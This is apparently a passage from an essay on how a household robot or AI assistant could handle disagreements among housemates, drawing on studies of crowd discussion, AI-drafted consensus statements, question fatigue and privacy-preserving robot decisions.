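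Discussion works very well when there is a right answer to find. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) had workers with opposing answers discuss them in a live chat. On a task like the one about where people lived, this raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for an earlier system that showed workers a single prepared counterargument. On a word-association task with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. In early trials, workers persuaded each other more easily when they referred to the instructions, so the researchers rewrote part of the instructions as five short rules that were easy to cite.

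Nobody can score Ana and Chloe's conversation for accuracy, but it may still be useful. If the housemates write down short rules, such as that the floor stays clear and the table may hold three things, they can refer to them the next time they argue about a cup.

Some apparent disagreements need information more than debate. Chen and Zhang's *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a procedure that first measures whether a case is ambiguous or people disagree about it. People discuss the cases they disagree about and turn the results into new guidelines. If a case is ambiguous, the organisers add more context to it. If Ana can't decide whether a room is tidy enough, the robot might tell her that visitors are due at seven. If she and Chloe are both sure and disagree, that news may not bring them any closer to agreement. Chen and Zhang caution that how well a discussion works depends on the participants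 and the task, and that a simple format may work less well than one designed for the purpose.

A language model can also do the drafting. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system they call the Habermas Machine on small groups in the United Kingdom. Members wrote their opinions on a political question. The system drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one that won a simulated vote. Members then criticised that statement and the system revised it. People preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

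This is encouraging, since the participants were discussing values and not looking for a correct label. But people can endorse a statement because it is vague. All three housemates might agree that the living room should be pleasant and reasonably tidy, but that agreement would not settle whether the robot should move the eighth item. A household mediator would have to draft a statement that specifies a number, a place or a time.

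### Reasons to say less

People often get along without sharing a concept. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021) argue in *Avoiding Conflict* that communication may require only that people's concepts are compatible, and that its aim is better described as avoiding conflict than as maximising agreement. They trained models of word meaning on different collections of text, which stood in for different life histories, and then tried to align the models' systems of meaning. The fit often improved when they combined features that didn't match each other, which suggests that differences can sometimes help two systems of meaning fit together.

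Results from text models are weak evidence about housemates. Kabbach and Herbelot also cite earlier research that suggests the opposite for machines. When people chose a word for a computer function, agreement was only 0.07 to 0.18, which caused real trouble for designers of word-based interfaces. Two people can adjust for a difference as they talk, but software that acts on the word alone may not detect it.

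Still, the objection is partly right. If Ana keeps her desk bare and Chloe keeps hers full, the robot has no reason to tell them that they disagree. Subramonyam and colleagues likewise hold that people need to agree only on what matters for the task. The robot could wait for signs of conflict, such as a chess set that Ana puts away every morning and Chloe takes out every evening. An assistant that gives Ana and Ben separate "urgent" flags could stay silent until both are about to tell the same manager how many urgent messages they have.

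**Tired users.** Each question makes the next one more irritating, and people who are tired of questions may answer carelessly. In the study of EgoAsk's smart glasses, most participants liked being asked during a task, but the study lasted only one session. A developer can account for fatigue by raising c with each question asked that day. If c is 1 point for the first question, 2 for the second, 4 for the third and 8 for the fourth, the robot could still ask about the child's drawing after two other questions. After three, it would keep the drawing and ask the next day.

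**Disclosure.** The fullest of the four levels of explanation can reveal what Ana told the robot in private. If only two people live in the home, even telling one that "another housemate" objects identifies the other.

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that avoids disclosure by negotiating with itself on its users' behalf. In the paper's example, a robot in a public building is guiding Alice, who has a small child, to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the pharmacy. Both have rated, from 1 to 5, how much priority various kinds of people should get. Bob gives 5 to people with small children and 4 to elderly people, so the robot judges that, by Bob's own standards, Alice should go first. It does this without telling him anything about her. If the internal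 negotiation fails, the robot uses a rule such as first come, first served.

In simulation, the robot decided within 1.5 seconds. The researchers did not test how people would feel about having to wait without knowing the reasons for the decision. Secrecy is also harder to keep in a home, because Chloe can probably guess who wanted the chess set gone. And if the robot always decides without telling the housemates about the disagreement, they can't work out an arrangement that it hasn't thought of. A better compromise may be for the robot to ask Ana what it can tell Chloe. Ana might let it say that she needs the floor clear by eight, without saying why.

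When users discuss a disagreement, the more forceful person may simply win. In the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, groups were more likely to reach agreement when some members wrote much more than others. The talkative members may have had better arguments, since among the agreements that the researchers could check, those from unequal discussions were also more often correct. But the same pattern would appear if quieter members sometimes gave in. Majorities, at least, didn't dominate. When two people disagreed with a third, the group adopted the majority's label about half the time, although the other half includes disagreements that were never resolved.

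That experiment also gave people protections that housemates lack in a living room. They wrote under invented names, recorded their views before hearing anyone else's, gave their final answers privately, and could say that a case couldn't be resolved. The robot can't make Ana anonymous to Chloe, but it can copy the other protections. It could collect each housemate's limit separately, show all three at once, and let anyone decline to agree without giving a reason. It could also treat any agreement as a trial and ask each person privately, a month later, whether to keep it.

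None of this is enough if one resident is afraid of another. Telling Chloe that Ana objects to how she keeps the room could put Ana at risk, and a question to Ana is private only if Chloe can't read the robot's records. In such a home, the robot should let Ana change what it does in her own space without announcing the change, and should not invite her to a discussion she can't safely refuse.
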